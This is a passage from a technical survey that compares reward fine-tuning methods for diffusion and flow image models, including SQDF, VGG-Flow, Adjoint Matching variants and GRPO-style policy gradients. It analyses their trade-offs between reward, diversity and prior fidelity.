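Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, dispense with the learned correction. Their method, SQDF, starts from the objective with a KL penalty at each step. The soft Q-function is the best value obtainable after a step to x′:

Q(x′) = λ log E_base[exp(r(x_1)/λ) | x′]

This is −λV(x′), so its gradient is −λ∇V(x′). SQDF replaces −λV(x′) with r(x̂(x′)), the reward of a predicted finished image. The generation step is x′ = μ_θ(x) + σε, where σ here is the size of the noise in one step. Once ε has been drawn, x′ is a differentiable function of the weights, so the reward gradient can reach them through the predictor and one generation step. This is the reparameterised gradient in the paper's title. It is much less noisy than a policy gradient and avoids backpropagating through the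 long chain of generation steps.

Replacing Q with the reward of the average finished image can be a poor approximation. In the worked example, it makes the guidance too strong by a factor of 1 + w/λ, where w is the variance of the finished samples that the base model could still reach. At λ = 1, this factor is 2 at the start and 1.5 halfway through. At λ = 0.1, it is 11 at the start and 6 halfway through. Guidance this strong can cause over-optimisation despite the KL penalty.

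Kang and colleagues make three additions. The first is a discount factor γ, which multiplies the reward by γ^k when k steps remain. Their full loss is

E[−γ^k r(f(x′)) + λ KL(p_θ(·|x) ‖ p_base(·|x))]

The discount gives early steps a higher effective temperature, λ/γ^k. If γ were 0.9, the first of 50 steps would have a temperature about 175 times that of the last. Discounting limits the damage from poor early estimates, but the optimum is no longer the target distribution.

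The second addition, f, is a consistency model, a network trained to map any noisy state to the clean image that a deterministic sampler would reach. It gives the reward model a sharp image instead of a blurry average, but it predicts a single outcome, while Q averages over everything that the noisy sampler might do next. At the halfway point of the worked example, for x = 0, the correct gradient of Q is 1.33, while using the average image gives 2 and using the consistency model gives 2.83. Since the consistency model's gradient is less accurate here, its benefit must come from giving the reward model more realistic inputs. Kang and colleagues also tried predicting the image with four DDIM steps, which made training unstable.

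The third is a replay buffer, which stores earlier samples, including rare ones with high rewards, so that they can be reused for training. Reusing them is valid because the best step from a state doesn't depend on how the sampler got there. The buffer helps preserve variety because the model keeps training on kinds of images it has stopped producing.

### VGG-Flow

Most flow models sample deterministically, and the methods so far have to add noise during training. Several of the researchers behind ∇-GFlowNet, now joined by Domingo-Enrich, wanted to avoid this. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment*, keep the deterministic sampler and minimise

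E[(λ/2) ∫ |v_θ − v_base|² dt − r(x_1)]

Let G(x, t) be the gradient of the lowest remaining cost from state x, now measured in units of reward. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the standard optimality condition of control theory, gives v_θ − v_base = −G/λ. It also determines how G changes along a path of the optimal model:

dG/dt = −(∇v_base)ᵀG, with G = −∇r at t = 1

This is the lean adjoint equation for a deterministic sampler. Adjoint Matching solves such an equation separately for each path, while VGG-Flow trains a network to satisfy it everywhere. Each iteration generates paths with the current model and then reduces three losses:

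- The consistency loss measures how far the value-gradient network departs from the equation for G.
- The boundary loss compares its output at the finished sample with −∇r.
- The matching loss moves v_θ − v_base towards −G/λ and updates only the generator.

As in ∇-GFlowNet, the value-gradient network starts from the reward gradient of a one-step prediction and learns a correction.

The VGG-Flow paper criticises direct backpropagation for finding only some modes of the target distribution, but the solution to its objective isn't the target either, because the objective's squared velocity penalty has no entropy term. In the worked example at λ = 1, the exact solution has a mean of 1.22 and a standard deviation of 0.39, while the target has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71.

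The objective may still preserve variety between distant types of image, because it heavily penalizes moving a sample from one type to another. Unlike reward-only training, it has a stopping point, where each sample has moved only part of the way toward a local maximum of the reward.

Liu and colleagues tested VGG-Flow on Stable Diffusion 3 with a 20-step sampler and 400 updates. Diversity below is the DreamSim measure, multiplied by 100:

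| Method | Aesthetic reward | Diversity | HPSv2 reward | Diversity | PickScore reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.99 | 23.1 | 0.280 | 22.4 | 21.81 | 27.8 |
| ReFL | 10.00 | 5.6 | 0.387 | 14.1 | 23.19 | 17.7 |
| DRaFT | 9.54 | 7.8 | 0.376 | 15.1 | 23.00 | 19.0 |
| Adjoint Matching | 6.87 | 22.3 | 0.359 | 14.1 | 22.78 | 19.7 |
| VGG-Flow | 8.24 | 22.1 | 0.386 | 18.4 | 23.21 | 20.9 |

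The HPSv2 and PickScore results are more informative than the more striking Aesthetic results, where VGG-Flow had gained much less reward than ReFL when training stopped. On HPSv2 and PickScore, the two methods reached almost the same reward, and VGG-Flow's images were more varied. Results for prior fidelity were mixed, with VGG-Flow's FID from the base model slightly better than ReFL's on HPSv2 (1161 against 1195) and worse on PickScore (1058 against 997).

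VGG-Flow also achieved higher reward and diversity than Adjoint Matching with HPSv2 and PickScore, even though only Adjoint Matching's objective has the exact target distribution as its solution. Adjoint Matching may have needed more than 400 updates, and solving its adjoint equation accurately can require smaller steps than a 20-step sampler takes. An exact guarantee at convergence doesn't establish which method will do best with limited compute.

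### Adjoint Matching with a deterministic sampler

*Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching* (Guo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses the deterministic sampler, but without a value network. It carries the reward gradient back through the base model as in Adjoint Matching, using dã/dt = −(∇v_base)ᵀã. The method no longer generates the exact tilted distribution, as the paper acknowledges, but training avoids the extremely large noise that the memoryless schedule adds at the start.

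They make two further changes. The first replaces the squared cost of control with a general increasing, convex function of its size. With a cost of (λ/p)|u|^p and ã = −∇r at the end, the best control points along −ã and has size

|u| = (|ã|/λ)^{1/(p−1)}

Setting p = 2 gives VGG-Flow's correction. For p = 4, the correction grows with the cube root of the gradient, so a gradient eight times larger only doubles the correction. Higher powers therefore spread the correction more evenly over the steps.

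The second change is to backpropagate through only the last few steps and compute the loss only on those steps. With one step and p = 2, the method is very close to DRaFT-1, because the adjoint is just the reward gradient at the finished image and the update is DRaFT-1's plus a term that pulls the velocity towards the base model's at that step.

The theory behind this truncation is weak. In Guo and colleagues' Gaussian model, the control is strongest at t = s²/(1 + s²), where s² is the ratio of the starting noise's variance to the data's. When the two variances are equal, the control peaks in the middle of the chain, and the first and last steps need equally strong control. Beyler and Bach also point out that truncation doesn't freeze the early steps, because the same network is used at every step.

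The experiments provide stronger evidence. On SiT-XL/2, a model that generates ImageNet classes, backpropagating through all 50 steps of a noiseless sampler raised HPSv2 from 0.183 to 0.290. Backpropagating through only the last 10 steps raised it to 0.316 and reduced the time per iteration from 84 to 47 seconds. With a noisy sampler, the scores were 0.279 for all 50 steps and 0.319 for the last 10. Truncating backpropagation therefore improved the score with either sampler, while removing the noise made little difference.

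Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned FLUX.2-Klein, a four-billion-parameter text-to-image model, for 500 iterations using HPSv2 as the reward. They measured diversity with LPIPS, a perceptual distance, between images for the same prompt. Coverage is roughly the share of the base model's images that have a fine-tuned image close by.

| Method | HPSv2 | LPIPS diversity | Coverage | Seconds per iteration |
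|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.290 | 0.505 | – | – |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.458 | 0.401 | 0.080 | 24.7 |
| ReFL-5 | 0.466 | 0.431 | 0.047 | 24.1 |
| Deterministic, last step, p = 2 | 0.413 | 0.448 | 0.376 | 32.2 |
| Deterministic, last step, p = 4 | 0.449 | 0.420 | 0.204 | 32.2 |
| Deterministic, last step, p = 6 | 0.470 | 0.424 | 0.139 | 32.2 |
| Deterministic, last 3 steps, p = 2 | 0.422 | 0.454 | 0.306 | 65.3 |
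| Deterministic, all 20 steps, p = 2 | 0.382 | 0.449 | 0.262 | 345.5 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that their approach preserves diversity better, but much of that advantage comes with a lower reward. The version with p = 6 and one step had about the same HPSv2 score as ReFL-5 and slightly lower LPIPS diversity. Its coverage was three times as high, but still only 0.139. At equal reward, the method seems to stay somewhat closer to the base model's range, but images for a single prompt aren't clearly more varied.

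### Weighted Adjoint Matching

Beyler and Bach give up the exact target because tilting can shift probability between types of image when the developer wanted only to improve the details within each type. Since generation settles coarse features before fine ones, they make control expensive early and cheap late, and minimise

E[∫ (w(t)/2) |u|² dt − r(x_1)/λ]

with noise that follows the memoryless schedule. Adjoint Matching is the case w = 1. The lean adjoint is unchanged, and the loss needs only one alteration:

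½ ∫ |u_θ + σ_t ã_t/w(t)|² dt

The method therefore adds no computation. Some factors in this loss become infinite at the two ends of the chain, so Beyler and Bach also multiply the integrand by 2t(1 − t), which cancels those factors without changing the solution.

They prove that the weighted cost adds KL penalties on the early part of the path. Suppose w is 1 + w_0 before some time t_s and 1 afterwards. The objective then contains the usual penalty on the whole path plus w_0 times the KL divergence of the path up to t_s. If w_0 is very large, the fine-tuned model has to follow the base model until t_s and can increase the reward only through what is still undecided then. The optimal control is again the only critical point, subject to the same cautions about finite networks and convergence. The distribution it produces generally has no simple formula, unlike the tilted distribution.

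In the experiment with two Gaussian clusters, setting w = 100,000 up to t_s = 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8 raised the reward without changing the balance between the clusters. With t_s = 0.25, the result was close to ordinary Adjoint Matching, because samples could still move between clusters at that time.

A second test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with average brightness as the reward. Zeros contain a lot of white and ones contain little, so tilting favours zeros. Adjoint Matching reached a brightness of 0.176, with 18.0% zeros and 3.4% ones. The weighted version reached a slightly higher brightness of 0.180 and kept the digits balanced, with 10.5% zeros and 9.1% ones.

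Beyler and Bach considered penalising the distance each finished sample moves, which would also discourage transfers between distant types. But the steepest way to brighten an MNIST image is to add the same amount of white everywhere, which would turn the black background grey. The KL penalty avoids this because the base model doesn't generate images with grey backgrounds.

These tests used small models without prompts. The right t_s depends on when sampling determines the features the developer wants to keep. If the reward depends on layout or object count, protecting the early steps would also block much of the improvement.

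### What each method needs

| Method | Is its solution the exact target? | Source of the guidance | Extra network | Sampler in training | Generation steps the gradient crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint Matching | Yes, with memoryless noise | Adjoint through the base model | None | Noisy | All, one at a time |
| ∇-GFlowNet | Yes, at zero loss | One-step estimate and learned correction | Small U-Net | Noisy | One |
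| SQDF | No | Reward of a predicted image | Consistency model | Noisy | One |
| VGG-Flow | No | One-step estimate and learned correction | Value-gradient network | Deterministic | One |
| Deterministic Adjoint Matching | No | Adjoint through the base model | None | Deterministic | Last few, or all |
| Weighted Adjoint Matching | No, by design | Adjoint through the base model | None | Noisy | All, one at a time |

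All six need a differentiable reward. When only reward values are available, Kang and colleagues train a differentiable stand-in for the reward and apply SQDF to it.

None of these methods needs to keep the whole chain's activations in memory. The adjoint methods recompute activations one step at a time, as gradient checkpointing does, but this is slow. On FLUX.2-Klein, a full backward pass made each iteration about 14 times as long as DRaFT-1's. ∇-GFlowNet and VGG-Flow can train on separate states or transitions, but they have to train a second network and keep it in memory. SQDF needs memory for a consistency model and a replay buffer.

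The second networks may not be necessary for good results. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that most of these methods, along with ReFL and DRaFT, fit one regression loss:

|s_θ − (s_base + γ(t)Ψ)|²

Here Ψ estimates the ideal guidance and γ(t) sets its strength at each time. Some methods also penalize moving away from the previous update. In this form, ReFL and DRaFT give zero weight to the pull towards the base score.

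Lee and colleagues treat the auxiliary components of ∇-GFlowNet and VGG-Flow as redundant and keep the one-step reward gradient. This simplifies training but removes the part that could have corrected the gradient estimate's bias, which they find is severe at noisy steps. Their redesign instead takes reward gradients from clean samples and trains more on the noisy steps that earlier methods had emphasized less. They report that their redesigns raised the reward more efficiently across four existing methods and kept a competitive balance between reward and departure from the base model.

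## Side-by-side measurements of reward, diversity and prior fidelity

The ∇-GFlowNet, Adjoint Matching and SQDF papers each compare the reward and diversity of their own method with those of direct reward backpropagation, starting from the same base model. Direct backpropagation usually ended with much less diversity. But the runs also ended at very different rewards, so the final scores don't separate how far each method raised the reward from how much diversity it lost.

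### Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three rewards

Liu and colleagues ran ∇-GFlowNet, ReFL and two versions of DRaFT for 200 updates each, with three random seeds. For each method, they evaluated the model with the highest mean reward. They measured diversity with DreamSim over batches of 64 images, multiplied by 100, and computed FID against the base model.

| Method | Aesthetic reward | Diversity | FID | HPSv2 reward | Diversity | FID |
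|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.83 | 35.9 | 216 | 0.238 | 37.8 | 563 |
| DRaFT-1 | 10.16 | 4.2 | 1665 | 0.370 | 19.0 | 1222 |
| DRaFT-LV | 10.21 | 6.4 | 1854 | 0.375 | 21.1 | 1164 |
| ReFL | 9.53 | 8.2 | 1765 | 0.367 | 19.8 | 1191 |
| ∇-GFlowNet | 7.90 | 29.7 | 317 | 0.353 | 24.4 | 1000 |

With the aesthetic reward, DRaFT-1 kept 12% of the base model's diversity and ∇-GFlowNet kept 83%, but ∇-GFlowNet gained only about half as much reward. The two methods' reward gains were closer with HPSv2, where ∇-GFlowNet achieved 87% of DRaFT-1's gain. Its lead in diversity was also smaller with HPSv2, at 5 points compared with 25 for the aesthetic reward.

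Liu and colleagues also report an HPSv2 diversity of 3.49 for DDPO, the policy-gradient method, which is almost certainly a misprint for 34.9. A diversity of 3.49 would mean that the model produced nearly identical images, and such a model should be far from the base model. But DDPO's FID of 681 is the lowest of any fine-tuned model in that experiment.

The ImageReward results look quite different:

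| Method | ImageReward | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.04 | 41.1 | 468 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.16 | 37.3 | 531 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.14 | 37.6 | 529 |
| ReFL | 0.14 | 36.5 | 597 |
| ∇-GFlowNet, with reverse loss | 0.22 | 39.9 | 501 |
| ∇-GFlowNet, without reverse loss | 0.53 | 35.9 | 638 |

Here the direct methods lost little diversity, but they also gained only about 0.2 points of reward. Their FID scores show that the images had barely changed. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues replaced negative rewards with zero in the ReFL and DRaFT losses to keep training stable, so images with negative scores supplied no gradient. The base model's average score was just below zero, so this probably removed a large share of the training signal. The result therefore doesn't show that ImageReward is a safer reward to backpropagate.

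### A flow model trained on ImageReward

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained their own text-to-image flow model on ImageReward for much longer, using 40 sampling steps. They gave the main runs roughly equal time, about 39 to 48 hours on two GPUs, and also evaluated some shorter runs. The scores below are averages over three runs, for images sampled without noise. They did not train on HPSv2, which is multiplied by 100 here.

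| Method | Updates | ImageReward (trained) | HPSv2 (not trained) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | −0.92 | 17.89 | 56.5 |
| DRaFT-1, short run | 1,000 | 0.63 | 21.92 | 38.5 |
| DRaFT-1 | 4,000 | 1.25 | 24.37 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40, short run | 500 | −0.10 | 21.93 | 46.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 1,500 | 0.42 | 24.06 | 36.5 |
| ReFL | 6,000 | 0.71 | 23.06 | 32.7 |
| Discrete adjoint, λ = 0.00008 | 1,000 | −0.55 | 19.73 | 53.4 |
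| Adjoint Matching, λ = 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.45 | 23.29 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 0.0004 | 1,000 | 0.67 | 24.12 | 39.9 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 0.00008 | 1,000 | 0.78 | 24.49 | 37.2 |

DRaFT-1 halved diversity. Adjoint Matching reached about the same HPSv2 score with diversity 10 points higher, and raising its temperature increased diversity further but lowered the reward somewhat.

The discrete adjoint row is the most informative about what causes collapse. This method backpropagates the reward minus the path KL term through all 40 steps, so it is full-chain reward backpropagation with a KL penalty. Its diversity is 53.4 with a standard error of 2.5, so it is hard to distinguish from the base model's 56.5. Backpropagating through the whole chain therefore does not by itself force a collapse. But this run gained only 0.37 points of ImageReward, against 2.17 for DRaFT-1, and any method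 that barely changes a model will keep most of its diversity. Training was unstable at the learning rate used for the other methods, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues halved it.

A closer comparison comes from runs that used noise in both training and sampling. DRaFT-40 has no KL cost but otherwise backpropagates through the same noisy chain as the discrete adjoint, and the two finished with almost identical rewards:

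| With noise in training and sampling | ImageReward | HPSv2 | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1.38 | 16.19 | 53.6 | 28.1 |
| DRaFT-40 | −0.56 | 19.98 | 42.0 | 24.1 |
| Discrete adjoint, λ = 0.00008 | −0.56 | 20.04 | 54.9 | 30.4 |

At the same reward, the run without the KL cost lost about a fifth of its DreamSim diversity, while the run with the KL cost lost none. The DreamSim figure for DRaFT-40 is doubtful, however. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues print the same mean and standard error for a run a third as long, so one entry is probably a copying mistake. The separate CLIP measure also shows less diversity without the KL cost, though the difference is smaller.

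Even if both figures are right, the KL penalty may not be the whole explanation. DRaFT-40 had 500 more updates and twice the learning rate. After 500 updates with noise, its ImageReward score was slightly below the base model's, so training seems to have damaged the model early on. Erratic updates could therefore account for some of the lost diversity. The comparison is moderate evidence that a KL penalty protects diversity when the reward gain is small, but it doesn't show whether the same holds at the gains DRaFT-1 achieved.

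### Why DRaFT-40 did not collapse like AlignProp

AlignProp's first full-chain run collapsed within two epochs. But DRaFT-40 without noise kept 65% of its diversity after 1,500 updates, more than DRaFT-1 kept in a similar amount of time.

Its lower reward explains much of the difference from DRaFT-1. After 1,000 updates, DRaFT-1 had a similar diversity of 38.5 and a somewhat higher ImageReward score. At this level of reward, there is no sign that the longer gradient path protected or destroyed diversity.

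The difference from AlignProp is harder to explain, because the base models and training settings also differed. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues clipped their gradients and used a reward that depends on the prompt. The same was true of the full-chain DRaFT run on HPSv2, which also avoided a sudden collapse. Unstable updates or a reward that ignores the prompt are therefore more plausible causes of AlignProp's rapid collapse than backpropagation depth alone. Repeating the AlignProp run with only the clipping limit changed would help separate these causes.

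### SQDF on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL

Kang and colleagues compared SQDF with DRaFT, ReFL and DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, again with three seeds. For the aesthetic reward, they followed each method until its score first reached 8.0 and plotted six evenly spaced checkpoints. DRaFT and ReFL reached high scores, but their diversity and agreement with the prompt fell sharply as the scores rose. SQDF kept more of both at the same reward. With HPSv2 as the training reward, SQDF again had the highest diversity at equal reward.

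They then repeated the aesthetic experiment on SDXL, a model about three times as large:

| Model | Aesthetic (trained) | ImageReward | LPIPS diversity | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.46 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| with SQDF | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| SDXL | 5.45 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| with DRaFT-1 | 7.18 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| with SQDF | 7.86 | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

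On SDXL, SQDF had both higher reward and higher diversity than DRaFT-1, so its advantage doesn't depend on where the runs stopped. DRaFT-1 may have been poorly tuned, though, because its reward reached only 7.18, while Liu and colleagues reached more than 10 with it on the smaller model.

The DreamSim scores are also much higher than in the other papers. Kang and colleagues say they average distances across all generated images, which probably includes pairs made for different prompts. If so, the difference between a cat and a snail counts towards diversity, and the measure could miss some loss of variety among the cats.

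SQDF still usually offered a better trade-off than DRaFT after Kang and colleagues added a KL penalty to DRaFT and varied the penalty weight for both methods. But they tried only three weights per method, from 0.03 to 0.04 for DRaFT and from 2 to 4 for SQDF, so the comparison covers only a small part of the trade-offs that penalised DRaFT could achieve.

In a harder task, the aesthetic score was available for only 15,360 images, and each method had to learn a stand-in reward from those scores. SEIKO, an earlier method that backpropagates the stand-in reward with a KL penalty, reached an aesthetic score of 7.80 and a DreamSim diversity of 0.24, while SQDF reached 7.87 and 0.53. SEIKO's ImageReward score fell to −1.69, so its images had largely stopped matching their prompts.

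Kang and colleagues attribute this to the method, because both use what they call an identical KL framework. But the penalty weight was 0.01 for SEIKO and 1 for SQDF, and a hundredfold weaker penalty could explain a large part of the difference. The SEIKO result at least shows that a KL term in the objective does not always prevent collapse.

SQDF's extra components changed both reward and diversity but had little effect on the trade-off between them. Removing the replay buffer lowered DreamSim diversity from 0.58 to 0.56 but raised the reward from 7.87 to 8.06. Removing the consistency model raised diversity to 0.62 but lowered the reward to 7.10. All three versions lost between 0.07 and 0.08 of diversity for each aesthetic point gained, so the components mainly changed how far the model moved in the training time available.

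### Equal steps, equal time and equal reward

Different methods can reach different rewards after 200 updates. In the ∇-GFlowNet experiments, DRaFT's learning rate was ten times lower than ∇-GFlowNet's, but DRaFT still gained reward faster. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward then selects DRaFT at the point where it has probably collapsed most. Comparing methods after equal training time is fairer to those whose updates take more compute, but the models still have different rewards.

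A reward–diversity curve removes this problem by plotting many models from each method. This lets readers compare diversity at the same reward and see whether a method is better throughout or only moves more slowly along the same curve. Liu and colleagues plotted a point every five updates and found that ∇-GFlowNet offered a better trade-off than the direct methods on the aesthetic reward.

Different ways of drawing such a curve don't measure quite the same thing. Checkpoints from a single run show unfinished training, while runs at different temperatures optimize different objectives. DRaFT has no temperature, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues compared DRaFT-1 at different training lengths with Adjoint Matching at different temperatures. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) instead varies the strength of the LoRA weights in one trained DRaFT model, which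 gives a range of models between the base and the fully fine-tuned one. The sampler also affects the trade-off. In *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models*, most of the best trade-offs for Adjoint Matching on Stable Diffusion 3 came from noisy sampling.

The conclusion can depend on which reward is compared with diversity. In the flow-model experiments, the short DRaFT-1 run and Adjoint Matching at λ = 0.0004 scored similarly on ImageReward, the reward used in training, at 0.63 and 0.67. Their diversity was also similar, at 38.5 and 39.9, with standard errors of 2.0 and 1.6. With noisy sampling, the short DRaFT-1 run had an ImageReward score of 0.91 and a diversity of 35.2, while Adjoint Matching at the lowest temperature had 0.88 and 34.5. At similar ImageReward scores, stopping DRaFT-1 early therefore preserved about as much diversity as Adjoint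 Matching, in less than a quarter of the training time.

The order changes on HPSv2, where Adjoint Matching scored 24.95 with noisy sampling and the short DRaFT-1 run scored 23.63. DRaFT-1 could close most of that gap only by training for longer, which reduced its diversity to 25.5. Adjoint Matching therefore kept clearly more diversity at a similar HPSv2 score.

Both comparisons are valid. Matching methods on the training reward tests how much diversity each one loses in optimising that reward. Matching them on an unseen reward also tests how much of the gain carries over to a separate measure of quality, so it is the better comparison for someone who wants to use the model. On the loss of diversity, these numbers suggest that Adjoint Matching has a small advantage at a given training reward, and that much of its advantage comes from reward gains that transfer better.

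There is also a simple baseline that none of these papers includes. Suppose a service returns a fine-tuned image with probability q and a base-model image otherwise. Its average reward lies on the straight line between the two models. If diversity is the mean squared distance between image features, the mixture has

D = (1 − q)D_0 + qD_1 + 2q(1 − q)|m_1 − m_0|²

where D_0 and D_1 are the two models' diversities and m_0 and m_1 are their average features. The last term is never negative, so the mixture's diversity is on the straight line or above it. A new training method should at least beat this.

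For HPSv2 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, mixing 84% DRaFT-LV images with 16% base-model images would match ∇-GFlowNet's reward of 0.353 and have a diversity of at least 23.8. ∇-GFlowNet's diversity was 24.4 (standard deviation 0.9), so this experiment shows no clear advantage for ∇-GFlowNet over the mixture. For the aesthetic reward, the mixture's diversity would be at least 22.0, compared with 29.7 for ∇-GFlowNet. The unknown last term could close that gap, but nearly half the mixture's images would come from a model with an FID of 1854, so matching ∇-GFlowNet's FID of 317 would probably be difficult.

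The mixture also shows that average distance can be a misleading measure of diversity. A set that combines ordinary images with near-copies of one strange image can score well because the two groups are far apart.

### Testing whether samples follow the target

A model can have a good reward–diversity curve without having reached the target distribution. The target has the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the base model, but other distributions can have more diversity at the same reward by being further from the base model.

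In the one-dimensional worked example with λ = 1, the target N(1, 1/2) has an average reward of −0.75. The distribution N(2, 1.5) has the same average reward and three times the variance, so it would look better on a reward–diversity plot. But its KL divergence from the base model is 2.05, compared with 0.60 for the target.

Something similar may have happened when Liu and colleagues weakened the base model's influence by raising its density to a power below one, which improved the trade-off between reward and diversity. Such a power flattens the base distribution and makes rare images more common, so we would expect more variety, but it also changes the target distribution. FID detects some changes of this kind.

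*Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models* (2026) provides the most direct test. It fine-tunes models on two-dimensional data with two known target modes and compares the covariance of their samples with the correct one. Adjoint Matching produced tightly clustered samples and had a much larger covariance error than methods trained on examples from the target. In Beyler and Bach's two-cluster experiment, by contrast, Adjoint Matching mostly followed the predicted relation between reward and cluster shares. A test like this is fair only if the reward equals λ log(p*/p_base), up to a constant. With any other reward, Adjoint Matching has a different target distribution, and missing the two modes would not mean it failed to reach that target.

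For images, one could estimate any average under the target, such as its diversity or the share of images with a plain background, by drawing many samples from the base model for one prompt and weighting each by exp(r/λ). The fine-tuned model should match those averages. If rewards for the prompt are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation s, the weighting reduces the effective sample size by a factor of about exp(s²/λ²), which is 2.7 when λ = s and about 8,100 when λ = s/3. If s were 0.5 on ImageReward, the exponent would be 250,000 even at Adjoint Matching's highest temperature of 0.001. This weighting can't be used to check the runs in these comparisons, but it could be used to check new ones at a much higher temperature.

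Another test doesn't require λ at all, because images with equal rewards keep their base-model odds under the target:

p*(x | r(x) = ρ) = p_base(x | r(x) = ρ)

A researcher could generate base-model images until enough of them scored as highly as the fine-tuned ones, then compare the two groups for diversity, layout and subject. If the fine-tuned images were clearly less varied than base-model images with the same rewards, the fine-tuned model would not be sampling from the target distribution at any temperature. This works only if the base model sometimes reaches those rewards. It should be practical for the small ImageReward gains on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but not for images with an aesthetic score of 10 when the base model averages 5.8.

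## Does the collapse occur without reward gradients?

Policy-gradient training tries to raise the same expected reward as direct reward backpropagation, so the point-mass lemma applies to it too, but it never differentiates the reward. Models trained this way also lose diversity, so this can happen without reward gradients. How much diversity they lose varies widely between algorithms and rewards.

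### Denoising steps as actions

DDPO treats generation as a series of decisions. The state is the prompt, the time and the current noisy image, the action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward arrives only at the end. A noisy sampler draws each next state as x′ = μ_θ(x) + σε, with ε Gaussian, so the probability of every action has a simple formula. The gradient from one image is

g = A Σ ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{n+1} | x_n) = A Σ (∂μ_θ(x_n)/∂θ)ᵀ ε_n/σ_n

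Here A, the advantage, is the image's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt. If the reward is above the baseline, the update moves each step's mean in the direction of the noise drawn at that step. No gradient passes through the reward model or from one sampling step to another.

DDPO reuses each batch for several updates and clips them so that the model can't move too far from the one that generated the batch. DPOK adds a KL penalty towards the base model. Flow-GRPO extends the approach to flow models by adding noise to the deterministic sampler, so that its steps have probabilities to adjust. It generates a group of images for each prompt and gives image i, with reward r_i, the advantage A_i = (r_i − mean)/std, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. DanceGRPO applies the same kind of training to larger and more varied sets of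 prompts.

### How much diversity the models lose

In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) trained a face generator with DDPO on the LAION Aesthetic reward. The aesthetic score rose by less than half a point, but the Vendi Score, roughly the number of distinct images in a sample, fell by more than half.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to pass GenEval's checks on objects or to render text legibly. Rules applied to the output of object detectors and text readers give these rewards, so they have no convenient gradient for direct backpropagation to follow. Diversity fell all the same. The table adds two runs by Li and colleagues, who used a KL penalty:

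| Run | Training reward | Diversity measure | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barceló: DDPO, faces | Aesthetic, 5.11 to 5.55 | Vendi Score | 10.3 to 4.6 |
| He: GRPO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GenEval, 0.63 to 0.95 | Feature distance × 100 | 21.8 to 15.6 |
| He: GRPO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Text accuracy, 0.58 to 0.93 | Feature distance × 100 | 21.8 to 18.2 |
| Li: Flow-GRPO with KL, FLUX.1-dev | PickScore, 22.60 to 24.21 | Feature distance | 0.214 to 0.209 |
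| Li: TreeGRPO with KL, FLUX.1-dev | PickScore, 22.60 to 23.66 | Feature distance | 0.214 to 0.176 |

The last two runs had the same KL weight, yet Flow-GRPO gained more reward and lost almost no diversity. TreeGRPO, which generates several images from one partly denoised image, lost 18% of its diversity. Policy gradients therefore often reduce diversity substantially, but not always.

Reward hacking can also occur without reward gradients. In He and colleagues' GenEval run, the images became noisy with blurred backgrounds. Their score on HPSv3, a newer preference model that training didn't use, fell from 9.70 to 6.73. A run with a small KL penalty kept diversity at 21.7 and raised the HPSv3 score to 10.17, but it reached only 0.81 on GenEval, compared with 0.94 for the matching run without the penalty.

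Some rewards even increase diversity at first. When Barceló and colleagues rewarded small JPEG files, the average file size fell from 17.3 to 5.3 and the Vendi Score rose from 10.3 to 13.0. Their run stopped long before the end point in the lemma, where every image would be the most compressible one.

### How one type of image displaces another

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, model the loss of diversity as competition between types of image. If type k has share w_k and average reward r_k, its share changes as

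dw_k/dτ = w_k (r_k − Σ_j w_j r_j)

Types that score above the current average become more common, which raises the average, so the other types need a higher reward to keep growing. Each type's share is w_k(τ) ∝ w_k(0) exp(τ r_k), which is the target distribution's formula with temperature λ = 1/τ. For example, as training goes on, two equally common types with rewards of 1 and 1.5 pass through the same shares as the target does when its temperature falls. In this model, stopping early gives exactly the right balance between types for some temperature. Real training only approximates this, because the types share network weights and can't grow or shrink independently.

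GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards can make the collapse fast even when reward differences are tiny. With two types of sample and no reward variation within either, the gap between their rewards cancels out of the advantage. Starting from equal shares, the lower-reward type disappears at τ = π/2 however small the gap is. Without the division, its share takes about 10 units of time to fall to 0.7% when the gap is 0.5, and about 5,000 when the gap is 0.001. He et al. warn that the division amplifies small, often meaningless reward differences. Removing it raised diversity from 18.2 to 19.4 in their text-rendering runs, but only from 15.6 to 15.9 on GenEval, so the division accounts for a small part of the lost diversity.

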